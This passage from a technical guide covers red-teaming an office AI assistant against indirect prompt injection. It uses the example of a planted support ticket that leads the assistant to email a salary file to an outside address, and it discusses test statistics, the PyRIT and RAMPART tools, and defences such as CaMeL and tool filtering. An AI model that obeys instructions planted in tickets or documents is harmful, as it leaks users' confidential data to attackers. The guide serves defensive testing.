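The team now plants the ticket and makes the assistant read it. This forced test shows what the ticket can do once the orchestrator has called the right plug-in, and the team doesn't have to wait through hundreds of runs for that call.

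A tester can force a call in several ways. In ChatGPT, the tester can name the plug-in with an @ mention. A developer who calls a model directly can use the `tool_choice` setting, described in Microsoft's *Retrieve a model response*. The value "auto" lets the model decide whether to use a tool, while "required" makes it use one. If ticket search is the only tool offered, "required" forces the model to call it. In Copilot Studio, the builder can insert a reference to a specific tool into the agent's instructions, which Microsoft recommends when better names and descriptions haven't worked.

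The team forces only the call to ticket search. It then sets `tool_choice` back to "auto" and keeps document search and the mail sender in the candidate set, so the model can follow or ignore the planted instructions. The salary file arrives in 20 of 50 runs, or 40%.

The team also calls the mail sender directly with the fake file and the outside address, and the email goes through every time. This shows that nothing after the model's decision, such as a rule against outside recipients, would stop the leak. The mail sender is ordinary software and should behave the same way each time, so a few repeats are enough.

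Forcing the assistant to use a plug-in changes the system, which limits what testers can conclude from the result. A model that must call a tool can't skip it and answer the question directly. An extra instruction stays in the context and may affect later choices, and an @ mention gives the model a stronger reason to use the plug-in than most employees' requests would. A forced test also can't show whether the assistant would reach this point by itself. A 40% success rate is alarming if employees trigger the attack every morning, but much less so if the attack depends on a combination of calls that almost never occurs.

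### Full runs

In a full run, the test employee types an ordinary question and the team leaves everything else to the assistant. The team makes 300 such runs with the planted ticket in the system and counts how many reach each step.

| Step | Runs | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The employee asks a question | 300 | |
| The assistant calls ticket search | 210 | 70% |
| The results include the planted ticket | 189 | 90% |
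| The mail sender then becomes a candidate | 63 | 33% |
| The assistant calls it with the outside address | 21 | 33% |
| The file arrives | 9 | 43% |

The attack success rate is 9 out of 300, or 3%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under these conditions would probably lie between about 1.6% and 5.6%.

The forced test alone would have given the wrong rate. Sixty-three of the full runs reached the point where the forced test began, with the ticket read and the mail sender available. If 40% of those had succeeded, the file would have arrived about 25 times instead of nine. Chance would rarely produce such a big gap, so something about the forced test made the attack easier, perhaps the smaller choice of tools.

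Full runs have the opposite weakness. If the mail sender had never become a candidate, the attack would have failed in all 300 runs, and the team would have learned nothing about whether the model resists the ticket. A small change to the catalogue could then expose an existing weakness. Full runs are also inefficient for studying rare combinations, since only 63 of these 300 tested the model's decision about sending the email.

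The company needs the forced test to find out whether a plug-in has a flaw, and the full runs to decide how urgent the fix is. If a plug-in fails the forced test but never leaks in full runs, the company should still fix it, particularly if a leak would do serious damage, because an attacker may find a wording that the team didn't try.

### Spreading the attempts

The team divides its 300 runs among combinations of the ten indirect prompts, three conversation histories and two orders of the catalogue, which makes 60 combinations with five runs of each. If it asked one question 300 times, it would learn little beyond the success rate for that question.

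Models can favour tools in certain positions, so the order of the catalogue is worth varying. In a hosted product, the team may not be able to change the order. It should at least spread the runs over several days and over busy and quiet hours, since server load can also affect the choice of plug-in.

The histories turn out to matter most:

| What the employee did just before | Runs | Files delivered |
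|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the chat is new | 100 | 1 |
| Asked about a ticket | 100 | 1 |
| Asked the assistant to send an email | 100 | 7 |

A likely explanation is that the mail sender remains available after the employee has used it. But the team noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and with nine successes, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in forty. The team therefore does 100 new runs with the email history, and the file arrives in six of them. The new runs give a fairer estimate than the original seven, because the team picked this history for its high score.

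The team should also vary the planted ticket, since the three histories and ten questions all test the same attack. If a ticket fails, the team should change one thing at a time, such as the subject or the stated reason for sending the file, to learn which change made a difference.

### When to stop

The team should choose the number of runs before it starts, based mainly on how much harm a successful attack would do. To rule out a success rate above 1%, it needs about 300 runs without a success, according to the formula in the previous section. For an attack that can only add a false meeting to a calendar, an upper bound of 5% may be enough, which takes 59 runs without a success.

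One confirmed success proves that the flaw exists, and the company can start fixing it right away. But the team should finish the planned runs if it wants to report a rate. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time, and many teams each stop at their first success and divide one by their number of runs. Their average estimate would be about 8%, because the teams that succeed early report very high rates.

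The team needs a different rule for new attack ideas, since there is always another wording to try. It can set a time limit of, say, two days for writing new tickets and testing them in forced runs, which use fewer resources. Only the best ticket then goes into the full runs. If the time runs out without a success, the report should describe the tickets the team tried and shouldn't call the assistant safe.

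### What to put in the report

Someone who repeats the test won't get the same sequence of results, but should get a similar rate. For that, they need the following details.

| Item | In the example |
|---|---|
| Goal | The fake salary file reaches the outside mailbox within an hour |
| System | Model version, application version, settings and dates |
| Catalogue | All six descriptions in full, in both orders |
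| Account | Permissions, linked services, memories and approval settings |
| Inputs | The ten questions, the three histories and the exact text of the ticket |
| Runs | 300 full runs, 100 further runs with the email history and 50 forced runs |
| Results | The count at each step, with errors and missing replies listed separately |
| Evidence | Traces, candidate sets and the mailbox's records |

The ticket's text should go in an annex that few people can open, since anyone who has it can use it. The report should also say how many times to repeat the attack. If the attack succeeds 3% of the time and a developer tries it 20 times, there is a 54% chance that every try fails, and the developer may close the report as a false alarm. With 99 tries, there is a 95% chance of at least one success.

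Errors need their own line because tools count them differently. According to Microsoft's *pytest Integration*, which explains how RAMPART runs repeated tests, RAMPART counts errors against a test's pass rate but leaves them out of the attack success rate. If the runs that leaked the file had ended without a reply and RAMPART had recorded them as errors, the reported attack success rate would have been zero.

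### Checking a fix

If an attack succeeded 3% of the time before a fix, 20 failed attempts in a row afterward are weak evidence that the fix worked, because the same run would happen more than half the time without it. To bring that chance below 5%, the team needs 99 failed attempts in a row, or 186 if the old success rate was really 1.6%.

Testing the fix takes fewer attempts where the attack used to work best. With the email history, the attack succeeded 6% of the time, so 49 failures in a row would be enough. But the team should also repeat the full set of questions and histories, since the fix may have helped only in that case.

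A fix that lowers the rate without bringing it to zero is much harder to check. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 1%, the team would need about 770 runs before the fix and 770 after it. Counting how many runs reach each step can help, because a fix that targets one step should change that step's share much more clearly than it changes the final rate.

The forced test then shows whether the fix removed the flaw or only made it harder to reach. If the company reworded the mail sender's description so that the plug-in rarely becomes a candidate, the file may stop arriving in full runs but still arrive in 40% of forced ones. If the company blocked outside recipients, the file shouldn't arrive in forced runs either.

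The team also has to repeat the harmless prompts, because a fix that stops the assistant from sending any email would pass every attack test. If the supplier updated the model in the same week, the team should run the old configuration alongside the new one where possible. Without that comparison, the team can't tell whether the fix or the update changed the results.

#### Keeping the attack as a permanent test

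A flaw can return when someone adds a plug-in or changes a description. RAMPART lets developers turn a red team's finding into a test that runs automatically whenever the agent changes. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* says a fix should also hold up against variants of the original attack. Microsoft's AI incident response team has used RAMPART on real incidents, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*.

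RAMPART can repeat a test and require a minimum share of safe runs, which is 80% in Microsoft's example. That threshold might be reasonable for an annoying but harmless mistake, but it is far too low for the theft of a salary file. A system that let the attack succeed one time in five would still have a 68% chance of passing a ten-run test.

Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about when a group of runs fails. It states that one unsafe run is enough, but also that a group with an 80% threshold needs only 80% safe runs to pass. Under the stricter rule, the same attack would pass only 11% of the time. A developer should find out which rule the installed version follows by running a test with one deliberate failure. For serious attacks, the threshold should be 100%, which is RAMPART's default.

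### PyRIT and what it can see

Testers can automate these hundreds of runs with PyRIT, the Microsoft toolkit on which RAMPART is built. Besides the attack components and scorers described earlier, PyRIT has targets that connect it to the system under test, datasets of attack prompts, converters that change a prompt's text (for example, by translating it), and a database that stores every exchange.

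*Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, published in June 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that PyRIT "does not natively model agent state, authorization, or tool execution". If an agent writes that it will disable the firewall, PyRIT can score the sentence but doesn't check whether the agent called the firewall.

This claim was already slightly too broad when it appeared. In Microsoft's *OpenAI Responses Target*, whose example output dates from March 2026, PyRIT offers a model a weather function, runs the function when the model calls it, and records the arguments and the result. The tester writes that function, though, and PyRIT runs it in place of the orchestrator. This is useful for a forced test of the model, but it can't show which plug-ins Copilot or ChatGPT would have offered the model.

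The feature also had gaps. ValbuenaVC (2026) called PyRIT's handling of tools "fragmented" in *FEAT*, a code change proposed in May. One type of target recorded a model's requested calls but never ran them. The type in the weather example ran only the last call when a model made several at once. If a model had requested document search and the mail sender together, PyRIT might have run only one of them. PyRIT also didn't support MCP servers. The proposal would fix all this for some targets and let testers record attempted calls without running them, which would be a safe way to test a plug-in that deletes files. It was still open in June.

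PyRIT has changed a good deal since the Alliance tested it. Version 1.0.0 came out on 24 July, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, and by early December the current version was 1.2.1. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT*, the toolkit's download page, it can test complete applications through web requests or by operating a browser. This lets PyRIT test the real orchestrator, but it receives only what the application returns, which may be just the reply.

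For a finished product, the team has to get the plug-in calls from the application's own logs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) recommends doing this and comparing the model's output with the agent's actions. Lutz pointed out on Talk Python that testing through the normal interface also keeps the team from accidentally testing a different model version from the one customers use.

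The Cloud Security Alliance's own test plan is less convincing. It sends 20 prompts about misusing tools, once each, and uses a scorer to classify each reply as a refusal or not. The target is less than 5% successful attacks, but even 20 refusals out of 20 would leave an upper bound of 14% on the attack success rate. The prompts are typed commands, so the plan doesn't test planted text. The plan's tables contain results, but these are probably examples, because the Alliance lists running the tests as a next step.

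The Alliance also says PyRIT makes "exact reproduction" possible because it stores whole conversations. PyRIT can send the same messages again, but the orchestrator may choose different plug-ins.

### Guides, automation and human testers

The Cloud Security Alliance and the OWASP AI Exchange, an open project on AI security, have also written a guide to red teaming AI agents. According to the Alliance's summary, the guide covers 12 categories of threat, including manipulation of an agent's goals, misuse of its memory and attacks through its suppliers. Under the guide, testers should examine the whole system, including its tools and the services behind them, and keep testing as the system changes. The authorisation tests include attempts to inherit another role's privileges and to bypass human approval.

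The guide is most useful when the team is listing attacks to try. Someone who had thought only about planted tickets might read it and add a poisoned plug-in description or a false memory. But a list of categories doesn't show how often the team's own assistant will call the mail sender, so the team still needs the runs to measure that.

In January 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published lessons from testing 100 generative AI products. It advised testers to start from what a system can do and where people use it. In the example, a tester who starts from what the system can do would choose the salary file and the mail sender before writing any attack prompts. The team also concluded that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and that automation helps testers cover more of the risks but human judgement remains crucial.

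Automation has gone further since then. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) extended its AI Red Teaming Agent, a service that uses PyRIT's attacks, to test AI agents as well as models. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an AI agent that takes instructions in ordinary language, then puts together the attacks, runs them and writes the report, whereas PyRIT needs someone to configure it. This could save a lot of work, and the AI agents that helped find ReLeak show that automated attackers can discover serious flaws in real products. But a tester who didn't set up the attacks may find it harder to notice that every attack started in a fresh chat, or that the scorer read only the replies.

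Manual probing is slow, so a person will miss most attacks that rarely succeed. But people are better than automated tools at noticing odd results and working out what caused them. The Cloud Security Alliance found that PyRIT multiplies the work an expert can do but doesn't replace the expert. PyRIT lets a person edit the attack prompts and make the final judgement on the results.

In the salary-file test, automation makes the 300 runs practical and counts the nine deliveries. A person reading those nine traces can see that most began with an employee sending an email, and can then ask what else an employee might do just before opening their tickets.

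## Defences that restrict the choice of plug-in or its consequences

To protect the salary file from the planted ticket, a company could try to have the assistant make the same plug-in calls whenever it gets the same request. It could also give the orchestrator fewer plug-ins to call. Or it could make a wrong choice harmless, so that even a badly timed call to the mail sender can't deliver the file to an attacker.

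Repeatability is the easiest of these to mistake for security. In the invented test in the previous section, the file arrived in 9 of 300 runs, which covered 60 combinations of question, conversation history and catalogue order. Suppose the company removes all randomness, so that each combination always produces the same trace, and two of the 60 now lead to a leak. The average success rate is still about 3%, but an employee who asks one of those two questions with the same history and catalogue order leaks the file every time. An attacker who finds one of these combinations on their own copy of the product also knows, before sending anything, that the attack will work.

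Repeatability does make testing cheaper, because one run of each combination is enough.

### Checking the plan before any call

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* proposes letting runs vary within limits. The company fixes the starting point and the conditions a result must meet, then lets the model work in its own way. A final check accepts or rejects the result. In the paper's example, a coding agent adds a check on bank account numbers to a payment system. Two runs produce different code that meets all seven conditions, so the company can accept either. A third run uses an unapproved library, so the final check rejects its code. The example is an illustration and doesn't show how often such checks catch real faults.

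This suits code better than email, because a rejected code change does no harm but nobody can recall a sent message. The paper therefore advises controlling irreversible actions before they happen. To protect the salary file, the check has to come before the mail sender runs.

The paper also cites an experiment on repeatability from Dhage (2026), *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*. Two models each did two tasks, calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying ten contract clauses. One set of controls moved the agent through four fixed steps with one permitted tool each, checked the tools' outputs and limited retries. A stricter set also made the model list its planned steps and tools in a fixed schema before calling any tool. The table shows the share of 100 runs whose whole trace matched the most common trace.

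| Task and model | No controls | Fixed steps | Fixed steps and plan check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen 2.5 7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen 2.5 7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The plan check made three of the four configurations fully reproducible. Dhage reports all four in the abstract, but in two of the Qwen loan runs the model failed to call a tool. The check also slowed Gemma, which took 41% to 47% longer than with no controls.

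This result is weaker evidence of security than it appears. Even without controls, the order of tool calls was almost constant in successful runs. Most of the variation was in the plan's wording, such as "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another. With the plan check on, Dhage's software logged the approved list instead of the model's own words, which automatically removed that variation from the traces. The model also never had to choose between plug-ins, because each step allowed only one.

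An office assistant does have to choose, and several plans may fit the schema. *PlanCompiler* (2026) describes a system that always turns the same approved plan into the same program, but its planner may write a different valid plan on the next run. Checking a plan against the schema also can't show whether it is harmful. A plan to search the tickets, fetch a document and send an email is reasonable if an employee asked for it, but it is theft if the instructions came from text in a ticket. Dhage's experiment had no attacker, so it doesn't show whether the plan check would stop attacks.

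### AgentDojo's tool filter

The tool filter that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested in *AgentDojo* narrows the choice of tools before an attacker can influence it. The model first receives the user's request and the full list of tools, and selects the ones it needs. The orchestrator removes the rest before the assistant reads any outside text.

If the user asks "What's waiting for me?", the filter might keep only ticket search, mail search and the calendar. The mail sender is then unavailable when the assistant reads the planted ticket, so the assistant can't email the salary file even if the model tries to follow every instruction in it.

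In the original test, the strongest attack wording succeeded 57.7% of the time against an unprotected GPT-4o, and the filter cut the success rate to 7.5%. The filter worked well because many of the simulated users only wanted to read something, while the attacker needed to send or change something.

Those figures are from 2024, and later results are less favourable. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) repeated the AgentDojo test on eight open models. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 harder tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it learns more.

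| Test | Attack success without filter | Attack success with filter | Tasks completed under attack without filter | Tasks completed under attack with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDojo*, GPT-4o | 57.7% | 7.5% | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, eight models | 16.9% | 3.0% | 37.4% | 31.2% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 4.2% | 55.5% | 4.9% |

The filter kept attack success low in all three tests, but it left the agent almost useless on the harder tasks. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need the agent to plan as it goes, so the original test could hardly have shown this weakness. Even on AgentDojo, *PromptArmor* (2025) reported that an agent with the filter completed only 18.8% of its tasks under attack, with an attack success rate of 0.79%.

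One kind of request the filter can't handle is a task that needs the same plug-ins as the attack. Suppose an employee asks, "Find our refund policy and email it to the customer in ticket 4012." The task needs ticket search, document search and the mail sender, which are also the plug-ins an attacker needs to steal the salary file. The filter correctly keeps all three, so the attack can go ahead. In 17% of AgentDojo's test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

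Other requests, such as "Deal with my most urgent ticket," don't specify which plug-ins they need. The ticket might call for a meeting, a reply or a document, but the filter has to select plug-ins before the assistant has read it. If the filter keeps only ticket search, the assistant can't finish the job, but if it keeps every plug-in, the attacker can use the mail sender again.

Long conversations are a further difficulty because, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out, planted instructions could stay in the context until a later request brings in the tool the attacker needs. AgentDojo didn't test this.

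Some researchers consider the loss of usefulness a reasonable trade-off. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) describes an 11-author paper that recommends designs that deliberately prevent agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

### How CaMeL contains a wrong choice

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, can handle the refund request without letting the ticket's text choose any plug-ins. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. In the office assistant, the steps would be as follows:

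1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the plug-in descriptions, but no tickets, emails or documents. It writes a short program that fetches ticket 4012, extracts the customer's address, finds the refund policy and emails it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the plug-in calls.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the ticket to a second model. This model has no plug-ins and can only return a value of the requested type, in this case an email address.
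4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Values derived from other values inherit their labels, so the address is marked as coming from a ticket.
5. Before each call, the interpreter applies a rule for that plug-in to the arguments and their labels. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the employee.

Suppose ticket 4012 contains planted instructions. They can't add a search for the salary file, because the planning model has already written the program and never reads the ticket. But they could make the second model return the attacker's address instead of the customer's. CaMeL's designers found this weakness in Willison's earlier proposal, which had the two models but no labels. In CaMeL, the mail sender's rule can stop the call because the address came from an outsider's text. The customer's real address has the same label, though, so the rule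 would also stop the genuine email or require the employee to approve it.

CaMeL's security depends on the rules. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with the rules switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but could complete far fewer tasks.

Other researchers have found a similar trade-off. The table includes results from *SecureClaw* (2026), which compares CaMeL with a newer defence.

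| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not tested | 49 of 97 (51%) |
| Xu and colleagues, 15 open models | 20 of 13,935 | 25% |
| Li and colleagues, four models | 0% | 0% |

The first and third rows are strong evidence that CaMeL stops the standard AgentDojo attacks, especially as 17 of the 20 successful attacks in Xu and colleagues' test were against one small model. The last row is much weaker evidence, because an agent that can't complete any tasks will rarely complete an attacker's task either.

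CaMeL's usefulness depends partly on how well it is set up and on the planning model. Without CaMeL, Xu and colleagues' models completed 59% of the harmless tasks on average. With it, one model failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs. The planner also has to write code to handle a plug-in's output before seeing any of it, so *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add the output format to every tool description. This is a small job that a company needs to do only once.

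Better planners should write fewer broken programs. Among the Gemma 4 models that Xu and colleagues tested, the share of runs without a working program fell from 22.9% for the smallest to 3.3% for the largest. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, whose failure rate would probably be much lower.

A better planner can't solve the problem with "Deal with my most urgent ticket," because the right plug-in depends on the ticket. If the program uses the ticket's text to choose the plug-in, an attacker who wrote that text controls the choice again. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports such a case, in which a user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The planner wrote a program that matched each instruction in the file to a tool, and the attack succeeded when the rules were off.

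CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that an answer is true, since a planted ticket can still distort a summary of the tickets. Its rules apply to one call at a time, so they can't easily enforce a requirement such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer, and close the case afterwards." Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole program before it runs. It caught all seven of the unsafe plans they wrote for a simulated security team, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose most of these plans to be beyond what CaMeL's rules can check, so the result shows that the gap exists but not how often it would matter.

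### Isolation between plug-ins

An application can also run its plug-ins in separate environments, so that text from one doesn't automatically reach another. Li and colleagues cite IsolateGPT, which isolates each app in this way. In the office assistant, the web reader could then fetch a malicious page without that page entering the context a model uses to decide whether to send email.

Isolation doesn't help if the attacker only wants to change what one plug-in returns. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing with planted text that makes the assistant always recommend that hotel. Isolation also doesn't make permitted channels safe. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandboxed application is allowed to send email, planted instructions can make it send private data in a plausible message.

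The 138 successful attacks on CaMeL without its rules show that isolation alone may achieve little, since the planning model was still separated from the untrusted text. Xu and colleagues found something similar with their own defence, CapLite. Before the agent reads any outside text, CapLite's planner commits to every call that will send or change something, and ordinary code then checks the arguments. With both protections, none of 7,432 attacks succeeded, compared with 1,258 against an unprotected agent. Either protection alone stopped most of the attacks, but 106 succeeded when the researchers removed the argument check, and 53 when they instead let the planner add calls after reading outside text.

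The barrier itself can also fail, as the sandbox around Copilot's code interpreter did in ReLeak.

### Minimal permissions

The most reliable way to stop a call is to remove the permission for it, as administrators can with the wiki tools in Azure DevOps. The company then doesn't need to measure how often attacks on the model fail. But employees who need to send email and read confidential files will keep both permissions, and they are often the best targets.

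Permissions can instead change with each request. In Progent, a model writes a policy for the current task and software enforces it. In Xu and colleagues' test, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 16.7% to 4.9%, but at least one attack still succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. The policies were also too strict in places, since the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 59% to 44%. On Li and colleagues' harder tasks, which use more tools, the completion rate fell from 53% to 7% with GPT-4o and from 52% to 25% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

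A larger model won't necessarily write a safer policy. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest. The larger models were also more likely to follow planted instructions without a defence, and the policies they wrote didn't offset this.

CapLite uses code, not a model, to decide which calls are allowed. The code works out from the tool documentation which calls can change something and which arguments determine whom or what they affect. It allows such a call only if the recipient, amount or file identifier appears in the user's request. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 28% of harmless tasks. That is slightly more than with CaMeL, and CapLite used less than a fifth as many tokens. CapLite doesn't check the body of a message, so if an employee asks the assistant to email Dana a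 summary, a planted ticket can still change what the summary says.

### Asking the user

CaMeL and CapLite both rely on the user for cases their rules can't settle. In the refund example, the customer's address appears only in the ticket, so CapLite would prompt the employee to confirm it.

There is little evidence on how well asking the user for confirmation works. Xu and colleagues had nobody to answer the questions in their tests, so they counted each question as a failed task. These questions accounted for 8% to 12% of CapLite's failures on harmless tasks. Li and colleagues' agents asked for confirmation so often that the researchers told them to stop. Neither study measured how often a real person would refuse an attacker's request.

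Willison worries that people who see too many approval requests will start saying yes to everything. In the salary-file example, the attack succeeds in 3% of runs without confirmation. If the runs are independent, an employee who asks about tickets every working day for a month then has a 46% chance of leaking the file at least once. Requiring confirmation lowers that chance to 11% if the employee wrongly approves one such email in five, but leaves it at 46% if they approve everything.

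The content of the confirmation message also matters. An employee has a fair chance of catching the theft if the message shows the salary file's name and the outside address, but very little chance if it contains only a general request to send an email. An option to allow all future emails removes the protection altogether.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most published success rates for defences come from fixed attacks, which the attacker doesn't change when they fail. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. These attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Two defences that mark outside text or repeat the user's request let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. The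 researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its automated attacker much less information and a small budget. The attacker could see only whether each attempt had succeeded. In attacks on GPT-4o-mini, five of the ten defences tested stopped almost all the fixed attacks, but only Progent still did so when the attacks adapted. One filter blocked every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adapted ones.

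Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user didn't specify the action. A request such as "Deal with my most urgent ticket" is therefore bad for security as well as for the tool filter, because it leaves the model to take its instructions from the ticket.

Two other tests gave similar results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well on fixed attacks. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets through nine configurations. The attacker eventually beat every configuration that relied on the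 model to protect itself. When ordinary code checked each reply before delivery, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. That test looked for secrets in replies, so it doesn't show that a similar check would catch a bad plug-in call.

These results favour defences that limit what the application can do over those that try to recognise an attack. CaMeL and CapLite have had less adaptive testing. Xu and colleagues wrote two attacks specifically against CapLite. The attacks failed in all 272 attempts against CapLite and succeeded twice against CaMeL. But people who test their own defence may miss a weakness that an outsider would find.

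### Changes to the test plan

A red team can drop a test only if ordinary software enforces the restriction. The team should first confirm that it does by attempting a forbidden call directly. The table shows how each defence changes the rest of the team's work.

| Defence | What the team can stop testing | What the team has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable planning | The same input over and over, if the whole system is repeatable | More wordings and histories, harmful plans that fit the schema, and actions that happen before the final check |
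| Tool filter | Attacks that need a tool the filter has removed | Which tools the filter keeps on repeated runs, requests that need the attacker's tools, and long conversations |
| CaMeL | Planted text that tries to add a call to a fixed program | The rules and labels for every plug-in, requests to follow a document's instructions, false answers, and poisoned descriptions, which the planner still reads |
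| Isolation | Text passing directly between separated plug-ins | Shared files, memories and services that could connect them |
| Minimal permissions | Calls the account can't make | Accounts with broader rights, harmful arguments in permitted calls, and any policy that a model writes |
| Confirmation | Silent use of a plug-in that always asks | What the message shows, what "always allow" covers, and how often real employees refuse |
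| Filters and trained resistance | Nothing | New attacks written against the installed defence |

Testing a defence separately can save a lot of work. Suppose the company installs a tool filter, and the team runs the filter alone 300 times on the employees' questions. It keeps the mail sender in six runs, or 2%. In the earlier full runs, the assistant read the planted ticket 63% of the time, and the file arrived in 14% of the runs in which the mail sender then became a candidate. If those shares still hold, the attack now succeeds in about 0.2% of runs. The team would need around 1,700 full runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed even once, but 300 runs of the filter were enough to show that the attack was still possible.
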